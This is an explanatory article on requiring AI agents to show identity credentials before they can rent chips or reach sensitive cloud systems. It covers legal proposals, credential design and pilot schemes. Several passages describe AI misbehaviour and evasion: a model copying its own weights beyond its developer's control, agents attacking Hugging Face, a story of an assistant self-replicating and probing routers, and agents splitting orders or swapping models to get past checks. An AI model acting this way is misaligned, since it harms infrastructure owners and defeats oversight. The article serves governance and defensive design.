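# Requiring AI agents to show an identity credential before they can use important computing infrastructure

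## What it means to require an identity credential from an AI agent

An identity requirement for AI agents is a rule under which the operator of important computing infrastructure refuses to serve an autonomous AI system unless the system can prove which person or organisation is responsible for it. Suppose a cloud company receives an order for two weeks' use of a thousand AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run AI models. The order came from a piece of software that worked out that it needed the chips, compared prices and filled in the form itself. Under an identity requirement, the company asks who is responsible for the software before giving it access to the chips. If the software presents a signed proof that names a person or organisation, and the company can verify it, the order goes ahead. Otherwise the company refuses the order, even if the payment has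 cleared.

No general scheme of this kind is known to be in force. Legal scholars, AI researchers and one science-fiction writer have made proposals, and some technical parts already work for other purposes. Two draft statutes, one in Argentina and one in the US state of Delaware, deal with the related question of companies that AI systems would run, and are easy to mistake for identity requirements.

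### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. For example, a program that is told to cut a laboratory's computing bill and then negotiates with three cloud companies is an agent. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits is not. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who is legally responsible for it. The principal of the program that negotiates the computing bill is the laboratory, not the firm that built the underlying model.

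The operator is whoever runs the computing infrastructure and decides who may use it. An identity requirement makes most sense for high-value nodes, which are computing resources whose misuse could do serious harm. Examples include a cluster of a thousand AI chips and the control system through which a cloud company creates and deletes its customers' machines. The requirement need not cover lower-risk servers, such as one that hosts a restaurant's menu.

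An identity credential is a digitally signed statement that links an agent to its principal and that others can check. Any program can claim to act for a well-known company, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature that passes the check. Software already presents keys and passwords to cloud services, but such a key generally just identifies which of one operator's accounts to bill. A credential is portable if other operators accept it too. The proposed credentials are closer to a passport, which other countries accept, than to a staff badge, which only opens doors at the firm that issued it.

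The access gate is the check where an operator admits or refuses an agent based on its credential. Passing the gate shows who is accountable if something goes wrong, but it is not evidence that the agent works properly or that the principal means well.

### Two meanings of "legal identity"

People who say that an AI agent should have a legal identity may mean either attribution or personhood. Attribution means that a record ties the agent to a legal person, which is a human being or a body, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A number plate attributes a car to its keeper in this way, without making the car a legal person. Personhood means that the agent itself, or a body that it runs, is a legal person.

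A credential based on attribution gives the cloud company the name of the laboratory that sent the agent, and that laboratory receives the bill for the chips or any claim for damages. A credential based on personhood may instead give the name of a company that the agent runs, and the cloud company still has to find out who owns that company and how much money it has.

An identity requirement needs only attribution, not legal personhood for the agent. In an AI Frontiers article, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) treat personhood as a further step that governments might consider once they can reliably identify agents, and they do not take a side. They note in its favour that a legal person can owe duties to obey the law, serve its principal faithfully and pay tax on its earnings. Businesses may also hesitate to contract with an AI-run firm that they cannot sue. The arguments against personhood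 are that tort, property and company law can already reach the people behind an agent without granting the agent any rights, and that an owner might use a personhood statute to escape liability by shifting it onto the agent.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works alongside cheap open-source agents that probe the neighbours' routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and the build of the assistant recorded in the logs is one that nobody will acknowledge as theirs. A court would need to know who was responsible before deciding who should pay, but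 nobody in the story can even say how many actors there were.

Thin identity ties each act of an AI agent to a human principal. Arbel and colleagues compare it with know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to establish who its customers are before serving them. Thin identity requires only that the acts of all seventeen copies lead back to the same household, whether the copies count as one agent or seventeen. But people have reasons to break the link. A fraudster will hide it, and even an honest user who fears a lawsuit would prefer an agent's mistakes to be hard to trace. Launching another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

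Thick identity distinguishes one agent from another as a lasting actor with a reasonably coherent set of goals. The argument for wanting it is that holding only humans liable is not enough. A principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a solvent and careful principal cannot foresee or watch everything an agent decides, since people use agents so that they don't have to watch. The same problem arises with employees. If a shop worker commits a murder for private reasons, punishing the shop alone achieves little, because the shop could not have known and the worker could easily have refrained. The law therefore threatens the worker with punishment too. To threaten an AI agent in the same way, with the loss of its money or its licence, a court must be able to tell agents apart so that it penalizes the right one.

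Deciding what counts as a single agent is hard, for reasons Arbel and colleagues set out. Agents act in swarms, and models from different companies can work as one team. A developer can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory piece by piece until nothing original is left. Copies branch off from an agent, and some exist only for the length of a task. Nobody can read an agent's goals from the billions of numbers inside its model, and behaviour is an unreliable guide because two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals.

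Much of this depends on whether AI agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent need not feel fear to do so, as long as it behaves as though it had goals and can recognise that a fine would interfere with those goals. They quote the law professor Jack Balkin for the opposite view, that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI systems cause harm. On that view, the law needs only thin identity.

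An access gate can work with little information about identity. The cloud company wants the name of someone it can bill and sue, and it doesn't need to decide whether today's agent is the same one as yesterday's. Hadfield and colleagues ask for somewhat more. They want an ID system to track the lineage of agents that people copy, split and merge, and to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years.

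### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", to provide both kinds of identity. It is a company that humans own and AI systems run. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, which many US states do not require of the owners of a limited liability company. An ordinary company acts through people whose authority a bank can confirm by telephone, whereas an A-corp acts through a secret cryptographic key, which its owner gives to an AI manager at the start. An action counts as the company's if it carries a valid signature from this key, and otherwise has no legal effect on the company.

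The manager can issue tokens, which are keys limited in purpose, amount and time. In the worked example, one instance may inspect network settings but not change them, another may research outside services but needs permission to spend, and another may approve purchases of up to $100. The bank or supplier checks the signature and the limits and doesn't need to know which instance is which. In the case of the thousand chips, the cloud company would see a token to rent hardware up to a set amount until a set date, a chain of signatures linking the token to the A-corp, and the A-corp's registered human owner.

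The A-corp therefore provides thin identity fairly directly. An ordinary company can argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp cannot, because the law does not recognize the sub-agent and treats its actions as the A-corp's own. The drawback is that a thief who gets hold of the key would seem to bind the company too, at least until someone cancels the key.

The owner would normally lose no more than their stake in the company. A court could hold the owner liable for more if they had underfunded the company, mixed its money with their own, used it as cover for fraud or directed the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues defend this limited liability partly because the protection would encourage people to put their agents inside A-corps, but they say they would accept unlimited liability if experience proved them wrong.

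The route to thick identity is more speculative. Every agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve anything, and the A-corp holds those resources. An AI manager that gives signing powers to a sub-agent with other goals may lose those resources, so managers have a reason to vet the sub-agents they empower, and A-corps that vet badly will run out of money and close. The surviving A-corps should then behave like single actors with steady goals, which fines can influence. Arbel and colleagues base this argument on the behaviour of ordinary firms and have not tested the mechanism on AI systems. The mechanism also works through repeated failures, so it is a poor defence against an agent that needs only one act to cause terrible harm.

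The passage most relevant to operators concerns a model that copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a machine outside its developer's control. The copy can't do anything until someone runs it, which takes chips. A seller of computing power has legal protection when it contracts with an A-corp, but not when it contracts with the stray copy, so Arbel and colleagues expect the copy to have serious difficulty getting computing power. Only sellers' commercial interest would restrict its access, and I would not rely on that too heavily, because a seller who takes payment in advance risks little if no court will enforce the contract.

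### The bills in Argentina and Delaware

The Argentine bill is a general overhaul of company law. Javier Milei's government sent it to the Senate in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). It drew attention abroad for proposing a new type of company, the *sociedad automatizada* (automated company), which could carry on its ordinary business through algorithms or AI agents, without employees. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company would hold the rights, debts and property and could leave most of its running to software, but a program such as ChatGPT would not become a legal person. Press reports often describe the proposal less exactly, as legal personality for AI.

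Accounts differ on how much human involvement the text requires. iProfesional cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who found that the original version allowed AI agents to replace people on boards. In CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, corporate lawyers say each automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that each would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced changes that would require identifiable humans to answer for such companies.

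Naming a human in a credential may do little to settle who is legally responsible for an agent's actions. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer interviewed for Pessarini's EFE article *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, doubts that a court could easily attribute fault or intent to a registered person when an algorithm made the decision. His objection applies outside Argentina too, to any credential that contains only a name. Creating a company for agents to run also does not give a cloud operator a way to check which agents act for that company. Arbel told CNA that the bill could benefit from specifying a digital ID for agents to use when dealing with people and companies.

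The company-law reform bill has moved slowly. The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, presented it when the Senate began considering it, according to Senado de la Nación's *EL SENADO INICIÓ EL TRATAMIENTO SOBRE LA LEY GENERAL DE SOCIEDADES*. Committee debate then lapsed until 11 August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026), and in late September Pessarini reported that the bill was still in committee. On 30 November the government called Congress into an extraordinary session for December, limited to a fixed list of subjects. GrupoLaProvincia's *Los 11 temas que Milei quiere tratar antes de fin de año* (2026) prints the full list, which does not include the bill, so a vote before 2027 looks unlikely.

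Delaware matters because many large American companies incorporate there, including 68% of the Fortune 500 in 2022, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken. Delaware's draft would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" with a single member, roughly an owner, an AI agent as its manager, and no other managers, directors or employees. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’: Delaware pursues AI-run companies initiative* reports that the agent would have to keep a log of its activities, and that the member would be liable for the company's debts only after failing to give it enough capital or using it for fraud or lawbreaking. The company could do any lawful business except banking.

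The state would test the idea for 30 months in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under special rules. A committee of officials would decide whom to admit, and Fasken adds that the statute would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Each company would also have to tell prospective business partners that they are dealing with an autonomous entity. That duty resembles an identity requirement, but it falls on the company, and neither account mentions a duty on cloud operators to ask. The member may itself be another company, so an operator might have to trace ownership through several companies to find a human being.

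Most criticism of the proposal concerns liability. James Comer, chair of the US House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that it could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, responds to such concerns by saying that the aim is to define who is liable. At the end of November 2026, the draft was waiting for the legislature to return in January.

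### How the proposal developed

The idea of an artificial legal person is older than today's AI agents. A 2017 European Parliament resolution raised the idea of liability for a class of "electronic persons", and in 2018 the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued for banning companies run by algorithms, which he thought would mostly serve criminals. The idea of refusing service as a means of control developed separately.

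David Brin, a science fiction writer trained as a physicist, proposed the idea in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. The essay was out by 7 July 2023, when Brin (2023) wrote in a blog post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, that the magazine had published a concise version of his argument. Brin thought that people imagined AI in three forms: as the property of a few giant institutions, as a mass of endlessly spreading copies, or as one supreme machine. He saw no way to hold AI accountable in any of these forms. He wanted AI systems to become separate individuals, each with a registered name and a "Soul Kernel" kept in a specific piece of hardware memory.

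The rest of the system could run anywhere. Customers, institutions and other AIs could query the kernel to confirm whom they were dealing with, and could refuse to do business with any AI whose identity they could not verify. Less capable systems would need a more capable one to vouch for them. Brin insisted on hardware because an ID code alone can be forged, if not by present systems then by later ones. He also doubted blockchains, which are shared ledgers meant to resist tampering, because their security rests on human theories that an AI might surpass. An AI that lost its kernel, through a court case or because the computer's owner disowned it, would have to find another trusted host, offer a revised version of itself, or operate as an outlaw.

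In later terms, this is thick identity. The kernel shows which AI is speaking and where it resides, and a human is involved mainly as the computer's owner. Brin also relied on rival AIs to denounce one another in return for memory and processing power, and he ended the WIRED essay by admitting he did not know whether the plan would work.

Researchers then turned to identifying the human or company behind the agent. Alan Chan and co-authors proposed identifiers for AI systems in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Arbel and colleagues class this proposal as a scheme for thin identity only. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan's group treated identification as one part of a wider set of shared technical systems. Gillian Hadfield, who studies the governance of AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Koh discussed identification and registration in 2025 as part of the economics of AI agents.

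The article by Hadfield and colleagues came out of a workshop in August 2026 that brought together 25 people from universities, AI laboratories, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. It followed an attack in July by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators traced those agents to OpenAI, but the article is concerned with agents that nobody could trace, because a criminal has hidden their origin or because an AI with no human principal is running on poorly monitored machines. It proposes a registry that ties each agent to a legal person, under a pseudonym in ordinary dealings. It adds that an agent might have to supply more than a basic ID to rent AI chips, open bank accounts or synthesise biological materials.

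### Three forms of the gate

Operators can voluntarily refuse unidentified agents. Brin's essay favours this approach because refusal can spread faster than parliaments legislate, and because countries and firms can gain by opting out of regulation. Voluntary refusal has the same free-rider problem, since a cloud company that accepts anonymous agents can win the business its competitors turn away. The workshop's design is also voluntary. A business may ignore an agent's identity, confirm only that a registered identifier exists, or ask for particular details. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could begin with existing and proposed standards, without a new statute or public body.

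The law can instead require businesses to refuse agents that lack credentials. Arbel and colleagues want to place obligations on both sides of a transaction, because they expect some businesses to prefer not to ask for credentials. An agent that takes economically significant actions would have to carry A-corp credentials, and a business that deals with it would have to verify them or face penalties, which might include sharing liability for any harm the agent causes. A person making an ordinary online purchase would face no new check.

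Requirements can also rise with risk. People show identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash in a shop, and Hadfield and colleagues would grade the requirements for agents similarly. Arbel and colleagues allow for a lighter version of their mandate that covers only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. A cloud company that voluntarily refuses agents without credentials can set its own tiers, or a legislature can write them into a statute.

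An agent that wants one chip for ten minutes might get access without showing anything, while an agent ordering a thousand chips might have to show a credential, the principal's name and proof that the principal had authorised the spending. Hadfield and colleagues do not say how many chips should trigger the stricter check. An agent could try to stay under any threshold by splitting its order, for example by renting ten chips from each of a hundred operators, and no operator would see the whole order unless they compared records.

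## What the credential states and who issues it

When an AI agent orders a thousand chips from a cloud company that has never dealt with it, the company has to rely on a body that has already checked who is responsible for the agent.

### How an issuer makes a credential

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes three parties to any such arrangement. The issuer signs a claim about someone, the holder keeps the signed claim, and the verifier asks to see it. Engineers call the signed claim a verifiable credential because any verifier can detect a change to it. For the chip order, the holder is the agent or the computer that hosts it, and the verifier is the cloud company.

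The issuer first checks the principal. If the laboratory is a limited company, the issuer might look it up in the company register and confirm that the applicant has authority to act for it. The agent's host then generates a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. The host keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to the issuer. The issuer writes a statement that this public key belongs to an agent of this laboratory, signs it with its own private key and sends it back.

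A digital signature is a number that depends on both the text and the signer's private key. A small example shows how this works in RSA, an older method still in wide use. Suppose the issuer's public key is the pair 3 and 33, its private key is 7, and its software has reduced the text of the credential to the number 4. To sign, the issuer multiplies seven 4s together, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check this signature by multiplying three 16s together, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the number for the text. If a forger changes the text so that it reduces to 5, the check fails. An attacker could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to factor those on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time.

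The credential is not secret, so a thief can copy it. The cloud company therefore sends the agent a new random number, and the agent signs it with its private key. The company checks this signature against the public key in the credential. Only someone who can use the private key will pass, and a recording of an earlier exchange won't work because the random number changes each time.

### What each field establishes

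The table shows a hypothetical credential for the laboratory's purchasing agent. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, a thousand chips cost $840,000 for two weeks.

| Field | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Agent 7F3A, with its public key | Identity: which key the agent must prove it holds |
| Principal | Calder Laboratory Ltd, with its company number | Identity: who is legally responsible |
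| Issuer | Northern Credentials Ltd, with its signature | Identity: who checked the principal |
| Permitted actions | Compare prices; rent AI chips | Authority: what the agent may do |
| Spending limit | $900,000 | Authority: how far it may commit the principal |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027 | How long the identity and authority last |
| Revocation address | A web address | Where to check for a cancellation |

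An issuer can confirm that a laboratory exists, but only the laboratory can decide that its agent may spend $900,000. One solution is separate signatures for identity and authority. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for organisations, describes this arrangement. An outside issuer vouches for a company and its officers, and an officer then signs the agent's permissions. The laboratory could then lower its agent's spending limit in an afternoon, without going back to the issuer.

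An agent can get round the spending limit, like a threshold on the number of chips, by splitting its orders between companies. The signed statement does not change when the agent spends money, so the agent could place an $840,000 order with each of three cloud companies. Somebody has to keep a running total, perhaps using what GLEIF calls a policy engine, which is software that decides at the moment of a transaction whether it should go ahead. GLEIF lists five candidates to run one, including the buyer's bank, the payment network and the buyer itself. It does not choose between them, and it warns that each has commercial reasons to want the job.

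None of the fields proves that the agent will behave well. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An attacker can also redirect the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, without tampering with its model or key. If such an attack made the laboratory's agent order chips for a criminal, the agent's credential would still pass the check.

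### Clones, forks, mergers and new models

A passport works partly because nobody can duplicate its bearer. Whoever hosts an agent can clone it by copying its files, and if those files include the private key, both copies can pass the same check. A clone that then changes separately is called a fork. Someone can also replace an agent's model without changing its name or key. Ramil and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model.

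The effect of copying depends on whether the issuer gives a credential to each principal, each agent or each running instance. With one credential per principal, every program that the laboratory runs presents the same credential. This takes little effort and is enough for thin identity. However, if the laboratory finds that one program is compromised, it has to cancel the credential for all of them, and it may not be able to tell from its records which program did the damage. Many organisations already work roughly this way. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% run their agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities.

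With one credential per agent, the laboratory can give its purchasing agent a higher limit than its scheduling agent and cancel either credential separately. But someone has to decide when a changed agent counts as a new one, and a single credential may cover thousands of instances of the same agent running at once.

Giving each running instance its own credential produces the most precise record. SPIFFE, an open standard, already provides the technology. A server checks certain properties of a running program and then gives it a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production, but stress that it authenticates the container in which software runs and offers no assurance about what the software will do next. The number of credentials is also a problem, because an agent that makes 200 copies of itself for a ten-minute task cannot wait while an outside issuer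 looks up the company register 200 times. GLEIF expects principals to issue and cancel agents' credentials frequently, perhaps "on the fly", and warns that this may strain any system that needs a third party at every step.

One credential per principal is enough for a basic access gate. Finer-grained credentials mainly help the principal contain damage and help investigators reconstruct how it happened.

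### Child entries in AULA

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify every copy of an agent without checking the principal again each time. Its design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), dated November 2026, includes a registry in which each agent's record traces back to a legal person. When an agent creates a copy or a sub-agent, the registry adds an entry under the creator's record before the new agent acts. The new agent receives its own credential, derived from its creator's.

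Suppose the purchasing agent creates three copies to negotiate with three cloud companies. The laboratory could allow each copy to spend up to $300,000. No copy could receive more authority than its creator has, and a separate mandate for the whole group could cap their combined spending. The laboratory could also decide in advance how many copies the agent may make, whether the copies may make copies of their own, and where they may run. Cancelling the creator's credential would also cancel the credentials of all its copies. A copy's entry would remain after the copy had shut down, so an investigator could still trace its acts to the laboratory, using a record that the court in Arbel and colleagues' story of the seventeen copies did not have.

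The method works only if copying goes through software that AULA controls, such as the function that an agent framework uses to start new agents. Someone who downloads a model with published weights can run it on their own machine without creating any entry. The system would affect such a copy only when a participating business refused its request. Blycha and colleagues call the method conceptual and leave future simulations to test whether it would keep copying within the registered population, and at what cost. They also have an interest in adoption, since they invite governments and companies to commercial discussions about the design. Nooriam, the company that developed the design's protocols, still controls their specification.

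Mergers and replacements are harder to fit into this scheme. A merged agent would have two parents and perhaps two principals, and it has no obvious place in a family tree of copies. For replacements, AULA ties each record to the system's identity and a defined state and later rechecks the tie, so an undeclared new model should fail the check. But the record attributes an agent's acts to the principal only while that check succeeds. A principal who wanted to disown an act might therefore benefit from a failed check, unless a contract or statute made the principal liable for undeclared changes. Blycha and colleagues provide such a contract term for unregistered copies.

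Ramil and colleagues propose detecting swapped models by monitoring the agent's behaviour. Their design records a hash of the model (a short number computed from its files that changes if the files change) and compares the agent's performance over time with what the recorded model should do. They prove mathematically that the scheme detects tampering under stated assumptions. In practice, a crude replacement should be easy to spot, but a careful one may be hard to tell from ordinary variation because even an unchanged model does not always give the same answer.

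### What a hardware-bound key adds

Anyone who copies a private key from an ordinary file can sign as the agent. A secure chip prevents this by generating the key internally and signing on request without releasing it. If the laboratory's key is in such a chip, copying the agent to a server abroad does not copy its ability to sign. Otsuka and colleagues say that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without some kind of hardware binding.

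Blycha and colleagues propose similar hardware for robots, drones and vehicles. A self-replicating agent that took over such a device could not extract the device's credential and present it from another machine. They accept that the agent could still run on the device's processor.

The chip's signature shows which piece of hardware produced it, but not which program requested it. A hundred copies of an agent on the same machine could all use the same key. A copy elsewhere could send the cloud company's random number to the original machine and have the chip sign it. An intruder who controls the machine can have the chip sign the number without seeing the key. To rule these cases out, the hardware would also have to show what software was running when it signed. GLEIF lists that as an open problem, because an agent's configuration changes and the principal's permission may cover only an earlier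 configuration.

Who owns the machine also matters. An outside company that hosts the agent may hold the signing keys, and someone could use them without the principal's consent through a court order or a break-in at that company. The cloud company in the chip order might also be the host, and it would then be checking a signature produced by its own hardware. Requiring trusted hardware would also exclude agents on ordinary computers. Ramil and colleagues leave it out of their design for compatibility.

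### Three ways to make a credential portable

A cloud company needs the issuer's public key to check a signature, and the signature is useful only if the issuer checks principals carefully. A credential is portable only if many operators trust the same issuers.

A government could run a single registry, as many do for companies and land. An operator would then need to trust only that registry for all the agents registered in that country. Blycha and colleagues want each country to have a home registry for agents whose principals are based there, independent of AI developers so that no developer vouches for its own agents. They cite a *Straits Times* report of 4 November 2026 that Singapore was exploring whether to adapt the web's domain name system to track AI agents and whether it needed a national registry. With a single registry, one break-in puts all the country's agents at risk, and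 the government has to pay to run it.

Alternatively, a government or industry body can accredit several issuers. It sets requirements, audits applicants and publishes a trust list with the public keys of those that pass. The operator's software accepts a credential from any issuer on the list. Australia uses accreditation for people's digital identities under a 2024 statute, with its competition authority as regulator. Blycha and colleagues would accept an accredited registry for agents too, which would spare the state the cost of building one. However, one careless issuer can make the whole list less trustworthy. Web certificates have the same weakness.

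A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that the holder creates from its own public key, without a registrar. Software looks up the name, often on a blockchain, and finds a document that contains the key. Ramil and colleagues prefer DIDs because people fork, clone and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that do not trust one another, and no shared registrar exists to name them all. But a DID proves only that someone controls a key, and they assume that attackers can register valid DIDs. The laboratory's name still has to come from an issuer that has checked it, so the cloud company still has to decide which issuers to trust.

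For a thousand-chip order, a short trust list of well-audited issuers looks like the most workable of these arrangements. Agents could still use DIDs as their names, and the list could include a state registry.

### The verifiable legal entity identifier

The closest existing system to an identity credential for AI agents identifies organisations and the people who hold roles in them. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a standard code for an organisation, overseen by a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. The verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI) turns that code into a signed credential. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) qualifies the issuers that give these credentials to organisations. Further credentials link named people to their roles, such as chief financial officer.

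For agents, GLEIF proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential to the chain. In its example, a chief financial officer signs a mandate that lets a treasury agent exchange currencies up to a set amount during a set period. The mandate can also restrict whom the agent deals with. The agent sends its payment instruction to a payment company with the whole chain of credentials. The payment company checks the organisation, the officer and the mandate, and confirms that nobody has cancelled the mandate and that the transaction is within the mandate's limits. The agent never needs the company's bank passwords. The agent's identifier would derive from the officer's key record, which would link the agent to a responsible person from the start.

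A cloud company could check an order for chips in the same way, although GLEIF's paper deals only with payments. The mandate credential is still a proposal. GLEIF has not defined its exact format or decided whether an agent could pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent or whether every agent would need its own. Payment companies also lack a standard interface for checking the chain, and GLEIF says the model cannot scale without one. The paper's two pilots, for supplier payments and for buying data used in background checks on companies, are only concepts.

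The vLEI would suit the laboratory because it is a company. A private individual with a capable agent would generally need another kind of credential, since the LEI identifies organisations.

### Estonia's plan

In June 2026 the Estonian government announced that it would create digital identities for AI agents, called "AI ID codes". Estonia is a natural place to try this because nearly everyone who would need to authorise an agent there already has a digital identity. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), a person or company could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a payment, or acting up to a financial limit. Users would no longer have to give an assistant access to everything they can do themselves.

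In *Built for Delegation*, an essay of personal views, Ilves (2026) says Estonia's aim is to extend its existing systems of identity and delegation to agents, without giving them new rights or personhood. He rejects the interpretation in some foreign coverage that agents would gain legal rights. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* later reported that agents would not receive personal identification codes but could act for a person in government portals, and that the person would remain responsible.

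Estonia's systems now in service are for people and organisations. They include the electronic identity, the X-tee data exchange and Pääsuke, which manages and checks who may represent whom. The work on agents has only begun. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a project page from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), describes a €1 million project that runs from May 2026 to April 2028. It covers how a public service can verify an agent's authority, while a related initiative covers how a person grants that authority. As of 21 October 2026, RIA had not yet settled the detailed architecture or tested it in a real service. Blycha and colleagues overstate the plan's progress when they write that Estonia is testing dedicated AI ID codes.

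RIA distinguishes between permission to read information, permission to act, and a person's approval or signature. Having one should not automatically grant another. Under this rule, the laboratory's agent could compare chip prices without being able to place an order, and a large order might still need a human signature. But the Estonian project is about public services, so it would not by itself give a private cloud company a way to check an agent.

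### Recognition across borders

Border officers can read foreign passports because states have agreed on a format, and they accept those passports because their governments have decided to trust the issuing states. An agent's credential likewise needs an agreed format and trusted issuers. Blycha and colleagues offer their protocols as a counterpart to the international passport standard, but other designs compete with them. Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial products for agent identity use incompatible formats, accept different issuers and represent delegation in different ways. A cloud company might be able to verify a foreign signature but still not know whether permission to "rent AI chips" includes running them for two weeks.

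The European Union has gone furthest in cross-border recognition for people. RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* describes an app that lets people identify themselves to online services and sign documents throughout the EU. The regulation behind it also covers companies and allows a wallet to hold a verified statement of someone's mandate. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an agent's permissions could take that form, but no EU-wide wallet for agents exists. The arrangements for people are also incomplete. Estonia plans to have a first version of its register of services that rely on the wallet at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and those services cannot register until it is ready.

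Blycha and colleagues also find that no digital identity framework in force in Australia, Singapore, India, Vietnam or the United States covers AI agents. Vietnam may be the first to adopt one that does, as a draft law that went to its National Assembly in October 2026 would give software an electronic identity that could be linked to its owner or manager. Australia and Singapore already have an agreement to cooperate on AI, and Blycha and colleagues think it could lead the two countries to recognise each other's registered agents.

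The vLEI avoids some of this diplomacy because its standard and oversight are already international, but it cannot make a foreign court enforce a claim. Even if a cloud company correctly identifies a principal in a country where it has no realistic way to sue, it can do little more than add that principal to a blocklist. If a cloud company accepts every country's registry, criminals will register wherever the checks are weakest.

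### Who pays when the issuer is wrong

Suppose a fraudster gives the issuer forged papers and obtains a credential in the laboratory's name. The fraudster's agent rents the thousand chips with money from a stolen account and uses them to attack a hospital, and every signature is valid. The cloud company loses $840,000 when the payment fails, the hospital has to repair its systems, and the laboratory has to show that the agent was not its own. If the issuer had instead done its job and the laboratory's real agent had caused the harm, the claim for damages would naturally be against the laboratory.

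There is no general rule yet on who pays in the forged case. The cloud company will often have no contract with the issuer, so any claim depends on the terms of the trust list or on the general law of negligence. Most national digital identity schemes have some provision for liability or redress, according to Blycha and colleagues, and Australia added a redress framework in November 2025. Those schemes verify people and organisations but do not yet cover agents. For AULA, Blycha and colleagues propose that the registry's operator should owe a court or regulator duties of independence, confidentiality and accurate record-keeping. Contracts between the businesses involved would divide most losses. That may suit two companies that trade regularly, but the hospital is not a party to any of those contracts.

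GLEIF leaves compensation for further work. It notes that a party who relied on a faulty check needs evidence of who verified what, and under what conditions. It also suggests that liability could depend on the strength of the check, as it does for card payments. An issuer that had met the laboratory's directors might then accept liability of up to $1 million, while one that had only read an online form might accept $500. A cloud company could ask for the stronger check before releasing a thousand chips.

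A bond could cover some of the remaining loss. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by Kevin Werbach, in a 2026 law review article, for several levels of agent registration, the highest of which requires a surety bond. Unlike a claim against a principal, a bond can still pay out when the name in the credential is false. It would have to be large, though, because a $10,000 bond would cover little of the cloud company's unpaid bill and even less of the hospital's losses.

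## How a computing node checks the credential and refuses access

### Which nodes need a gate

An operator first has to decide which of its systems count as high-value nodes, because requiring credentials on every server would annoy its customers for little gain. It could base the decision on how much computing power an agent wants, what the node controls, or how much damage a single session could do.

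The amount of computing power is the easiest criterion to apply because the order already includes it. A thousand chips for two weeks comes to 336,000 chip-hours, and an operator might demand a credential for anything above 10,000. This works when an attacker wants the chips themselves, for example to run copies of a stolen model. It doesn't work for a cloud company's control system, because a command that deletes a customer's machines uses almost no computing power.

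An operator that decides where to check credentials based on what each node controls can list its sensitive systems, such as the control system and the store of encryption keys, and put a gate in front of each one, whatever the size of the request. The lighter mandate that Arbel and colleagues describe follows a similar principle, but it lists fields such as healthcare instead of machines. It could also cover driving, where AI systems inevitably affect strangers, and industries where one side of a deal knows much more than the other. Operators would have to decide which particular systems in those fields need a gate. A hospital's car-park booking page and its drug-dispensing system both belong to healthcare, but only the dispensing system needs a strict gate.

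The damage one session could do is closest to the real concern and the hardest to measure. An agent that can only read the control system's list of machines might leak information, while one that can delete machines might take hundreds of businesses offline within seconds. The operator can roughly estimate the damage from the worst action the session allows, how often the agent could repeat it before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could undo it. These estimates will sometimes be too low, because attackers look for permissions that seem harmless separately but are harmful in combination.

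The tests work best together. An operator could list its sensitive systems, add a threshold for chip orders, and use the likely damage from a session to decide how strict each gate should be.

### Where the check happens

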